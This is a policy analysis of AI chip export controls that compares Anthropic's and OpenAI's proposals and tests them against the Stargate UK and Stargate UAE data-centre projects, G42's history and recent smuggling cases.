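In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked companies how it should run its AI exports program. Benjamin Schwartz, OpenAI's head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, answered that the world was moving toward two sets of AI technology, one Chinese and one democratic, and that every country would end up using one of them, according to Washington Technology. He recommended "US-anchored consortia", which would give foreign partners a stake in American technology and American companies a stake in the success of leading foreign companies.

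Schwartz's prediction is too simple, because countries can combine American chips with Chinese models. His consortia may have a security benefit that the tiers lacked, since a foreign company that earns money from an American data center has a reason to protect it, and its government might too. But the company may also get closer to the chips and the staff who run them, so security depends heavily on who controls the site. In March OpenAI had listed corporate control as a security requirement.

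IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, another response to Commerce, recommended setting guardrails for export promotion and letting American companies without foreign partners join the program without forming a consortium. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their objection also applies to OpenAI's argument, because a sale that would have happened without government help is not evidence that the help kept a country from choosing China.

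The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June does not mention export controls or data centers abroad, although the company described its list as "not exhaustive." In the agenda, OpenAI supported a leading US role in setting international standards for advanced AI and called for the US government to develop a system of independent assessments for AI models. The company had not offered this kind of outside checking for its foreign data centers in the 2025 security paper.

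OpenAI has since become an "anchor partner" in the exports program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence" (OpenAI, November 2026). The department has selected 33 consortia, according to Stan (2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The administration does not appear to be choosing between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's, since it planned to include both companies among more than two dozen "national champions" that would get its help selling abroad, according to Stan (2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*).

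### The partner countries and Stargate UK

OpenAI counted 11 partner countries in January 2026: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Malta and Chile have since joined, bringing the total to at least 13. The deals differ greatly. Malta's gives citizens free access to a paid version of ChatGPT. Chile's, from November 2026, covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups, but it is not binding and commits neither side to invest, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

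Six of the first 11 partnerships included new data centers or other computing capacity: those with Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. Of these, only Argentina and the UAE were in Tier 2. The other four had no cap under the Diffusion Rule, so OpenAI did not need the tiers redrawn to build there.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the data center company Nscale. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later, according to *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025). The chips were for work that had to stay under British jurisdiction, in areas such as public services, finance and national security. OpenAI's argument is strongest for local needs like these, in a democracy that is a close ally of the United States.

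OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, saying it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. Industrial electricity in Britain costs about four times as much as in the United States, according to *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026). By September George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, was looking for data center partners in Canada because of its energy and land. A government that passes any test of democratic values can therefore still lose a data center to a country with cheaper power. Export caps can't explain the pause or the search in Canada, because both countries were in Tier 1.

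## Stargate UAE and the points on which the companies disagree

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE on May 22, 2025, nine days after the Trump administration said it would drop the Diffusion Rule. The site is much larger than anything planned for Stargate UK, and the United Arab Emirates was a Tier 2 country under that rule, so the project is a useful test of what Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed that spring.

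OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's partners are the Emirati AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI wrote that the project would help allies get AI "responsibly and securely" and that it had coordinated closely with the US government. It did not name a security standard or say who would inspect the site.

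### The governments' terms and G42's history

A week earlier, the American and Emirati governments had announced the five-gigawatt campus that Stargate UAE belongs to. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion," and the two governments would work together to check who uses the computing. The governments reserved the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The White House added that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and would finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. OpenAI for Countries had not set a ratio between data centers abroad and those in the United States.

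The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That promise mattered because G42 had used Huawei equipment and an affiliated fund had held shares in ByteDance. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company said it had sold its Chinese holdings and was removing Chinese hardware. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement that included security assurances to the U.S. and UAE governments.

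Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, controls G42, the company building the site. As the country's national security adviser, he also has a large say in how the state guards it.

The chips needed export licenses, which came after the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish. By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule would have let G42 hold in the UAE at the end of 2025, even as an approved national operator.

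### The war, the redesign and the first 200 megawatts

In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor, expected Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts to be completed in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). War broke out in February 2026. The United States and Israel bombed Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

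In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed it on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked.

By September, officials were planning to spread most of the five-gigawatt campus over several sites in the UAE, according to Reuters' anonymous sources. The officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to continue at its current site with some added protection. G42 replied that work was going as planned.

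The date for the first 200 megawatts has slipped a little. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the opening before the end of the year, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026. On November 23, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, listed the site as under construction with no working capacity and estimated that 200 megawatts would start in December. Its newest satellite image was a year old, so it is unclear whether the first phase was running in early December 2026.

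OpenAI's models are already running in the UAE. On November 2 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, and two of the projects use chips in UAE data centers, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). One is for the state oil company ADNOC, and the other helps officials check food imports against regulations. The announcement did not identify the data centers, but OpenAI presumably keeps model weights there, so theft is already a risk before Stargate UAE opens.

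### How the site compares with both sets of requirements

The comparison in the table is the author's. It treats the UAE as one of Anthropic's high-risk countries and does not show what Anthropic thinks of the project. The first phase would exceed Anthropic's limit of 50,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that phase at 253,000 H100 equivalents, which is about 67,000 GB300s even by CSIS's conversion.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
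|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a signed agreement with Washington | Met | The governments agreed on a partnership in May 2025, though how far it binds the UAE is unclear |
| Anthropic: host aligns its export controls | Not publicly known | The UAE promised closer alignment of its national security regulations |
| Anthropic: host acts against smuggling and Chinese remote access | Not publicly known | The UAE promised to prevent diversion and help check customers; the detailed measures are not public |
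| Anthropic: host stops its companies from working with the Chinese military | Not publicly known | The promise to cut AI ties may not cover other military work |
| OpenAI, Tier I: country commits to democratic AI | Not publicly known | OpenAI called its program "rooted in democratic values," but did not cite an Emirati commitment to its three principles |
| OpenAI, Tier I: relatively low risk of diversion | Not publicly known | G42 says it has cut its Chinese ties; Washington still requires licenses |
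| OpenAI, Tier I: no links to, or use by, Chinese military or intelligence services; no use by human rights violators | Not publicly known | The site's customer rules are not public |
| OpenAI, Tier I: no Chinese equipment or unsafe models | Not publicly known | Nvidia and Cisco are suppliers, but there is no public list of all equipment and models |
| OpenAI, Tier I: control by Tier I companies | Unmet, unless the UAE is in Tier I | G42 is building the site and probably owns the chips |
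| OpenAI, Tier I: updated controls on cybersecurity, weights and staff | Not publicly known | The Commerce Department did not publish G42's license conditions |
| OpenAI, Tier II: extra governance controls | Not publicly known | Same |
| OpenAI, Tier II: hardware protections against diversion | Not publicly known | Same |

US officials may know the answers for many of these rows. The deal between the governments resembles Anthropic's proposal more than OpenAI's, because the UAE made promises to Washington related to each of Anthropic's three duties. OpenAI's requirement on corporate control is the hardest to satisfy. TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE* reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, which gives American companies day-to-day control but not ownership.

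### What the companies asked for in 2025

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries | Keep them in Tier 2, with promotion for good security | Move them to Tier I unless they have a bad record | Countries can earn better access |
| Quantity | Keep country caps and lower the no-license threshold | End country caps | None |
| Host governments | Binding agreements for high-risk countries with large sites | Commitment to democratic AI, plus a compact on shared standards | Hosts should accept some duties |
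| Data centers | Measures against smuggling and remote access | Controls on ownership, equipment, weights and staff | Security should be a condition of access |
| China | Tight controls and more money for enforcement | Strict, possibly wider controls and bans on Huawei chips | Keep advanced American chips from China |

### Should most countries face limits by default?

The largest smuggling case since Anthropic's April letter supports Anthropic's position. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that the group sent many of them on to China. They also alleged that the group used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a Tier 2 country would have needed a license or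 approval to buy that many servers. The purchases were worth more than 60 times an order at the rule's no-license threshold.

The US government extended its license requirements to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia only in November 2026. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would have had to wait until a country failed to meet the security conditions before restricting that country, and by then many chips could have reached China.

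A cap on chip exports to Malaysia or the UAE would not, however, have stopped a network that the Justice Department described in December 2025, because it worked from inside the United States. The network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100s and newer H200s, using false labels and paperwork.

Limits by default would also give BIS more applications to review, when it was already asking for its enforcement budget to be more than doubled. If it can't process them, the limits mostly delay honest buyers. But weak enforcement is a problem for OpenAI's approach too, since a country may have a clean record only because nobody looked for violations.

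The UAE's experience supports starting with restrictions. The UAE needed licenses for chips, so Washington could ask it for customer checks, investment in America and a break with China. A country with free access to chips would have had much less reason to agree. However, Washington did not need a fixed cap to get those promises.

Random inspections could settle much of this. BIS could pick sites in countries with no known smuggling cases, check the chips' serial numbers and turn the machines on to expose dummies. If almost no chips were missing, OpenAI's default would look right. If chips were disappearing at about the same rate as in the five countries that the Commerce Department singled out in November, the case for limits everywhere would be strong.

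### Is a large site abroad a risk even when it is well guarded?

Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have computing power equal to about 2.02 million H100s by early 2028. Under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, an American company would have needed about 29 million in total before it could put that many in the UAE. The world had roughly 44 million in mid-2026, based on Epoch AI's figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). If G42 owns the chips, the limit would have been lower, at 320,000 H100s in 2027. The rule gives newer chips more weight than Epoch AI's unit does, so the real gap is probably wider.

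The site is not enormous by American standards, though. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents at the New Mexico site by late 2028, about two and a half times as many as in Abu Dhabi. This is evidence that the United States will not soon depend on the Gulf to run its AI.

The war added a danger that neither company emphasized in 2025. Destroying a data center cuts off its customers' computing, even though the attacker gets neither the chips nor the model weights. OpenAI can limit that damage by keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere. The UAE's ministries might find it harder to move their work if the law requires their data to stay in the country.

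Dispersal helps protect against missiles, but it doesn't reduce dependence on the host because every site would still be in the UAE. It could also make inspection harder, since more sites mean more entrances and more staff with access, and outside groups such as Epoch AI can't use satellites to track construction inside a mountain.

OpenAI could test how much it depends on its Gulf capacity by shutting that capacity off for a day and publishing the effect on American users. The offshoring argument depends on what is delaying data centers in the United States. If finished buildings with power lack chips while Nvidia ships to Abu Dhabi, Anthropic is right about displacement, but if there isn't enough power to run the chips, the UAE is using hardware that would otherwise sit idle.

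### Should Washington rely on the host government or the operator?

The duties Anthropic proposed in 2025 applied to host governments, while most of OpenAI's requirements applied to data centers and their owners. Anthropic has since put more emphasis on the operator. Stargate UAE uses both approaches, since the UAE has made promises to Washington and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster.

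An operator can monitor the chips every day and cut off a customer within minutes, but only the host state can promise to prosecute smugglers and stop soldiers ordered to seize the building. In Abu Dhabi, those promises may be unusually easy to keep because the official who controls G42 also advises the president on national security. For the same reason, there may be no independent Emirati official with an interest in reporting a violation.

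The Super Micro allegations show that paperwork proves little when a buyer is willing to lie. Chips in a cluster that OpenAI uses continuously would be harder to fake, because OpenAI would notice if they stopped working. Remote access is more difficult to police. EconoTimes reports that G42's chief executive wants to make AI services an Emirati export. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold for Chinese-owned customers of about 760 H100s, which is 0.3% of the first phase, so the customer checks have to detect quite small tenants.

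Surprise inspections would provide the most useful evidence. Officials could compare how often inspectors find missing chips and hidden Chinese customers at American-run sites in countries without agreements and at locally run sites in countries that have signed one. Publishing the license conditions for Stargate UAE would at least show which duties fall to G42, the American operators and the state respectively.

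### Should a host's politics count?

Anthropic's three conditions did not require democracy, while OpenAI's test for Tier I included a commitment to democratic AI. Two months after proposing that test, OpenAI chose the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, for its first project abroad.

A country's form of government does not seem to predict well whether chips will be diverted. Smugglers have operated from the United States and South Korea, both democracies. The UAE is also a close military partner of the United States, and Iran attacked it partly because it hosts American troops. The form of government matters more for how a state uses AI at home and whether a company could challenge a seizure in an independent court.

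The government use OpenAI has described in Abu Dhabi looks harmless so far. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that in the food import project, each assessment can be traced to a rule and officials make the final decision. But OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to spread its models across government, business and education. The announcement did not specify whether "government" includes the police or intelligence services.

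A public register of which Emirati agencies use the models, and for what, would show whether the UAE follows OpenAI's principle that governments should not use AI to amass power. Even with a complete register, people would still disagree about values. Some will object to making an unelected government more capable even if it never misuses the technology, and others will think Emiratis should have better public services regardless of who governs them.

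### What each company stands to gain

OpenAI gets a large cluster, apparently without having to own it, and customers that include ministries, an oil company and a sovereign fund. It may also get investment from funds in the region, which were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A company in that position has reasons to judge its host generously and to avoid public arguments about security terms.

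Anthropic competes with OpenAI for chips and customers, so limits on Gulf data centers would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. But Anthropic also has an interest in good relations with Abu Dhabi. MGX, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, was among the lead investors in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round and had already invested in OpenAI.
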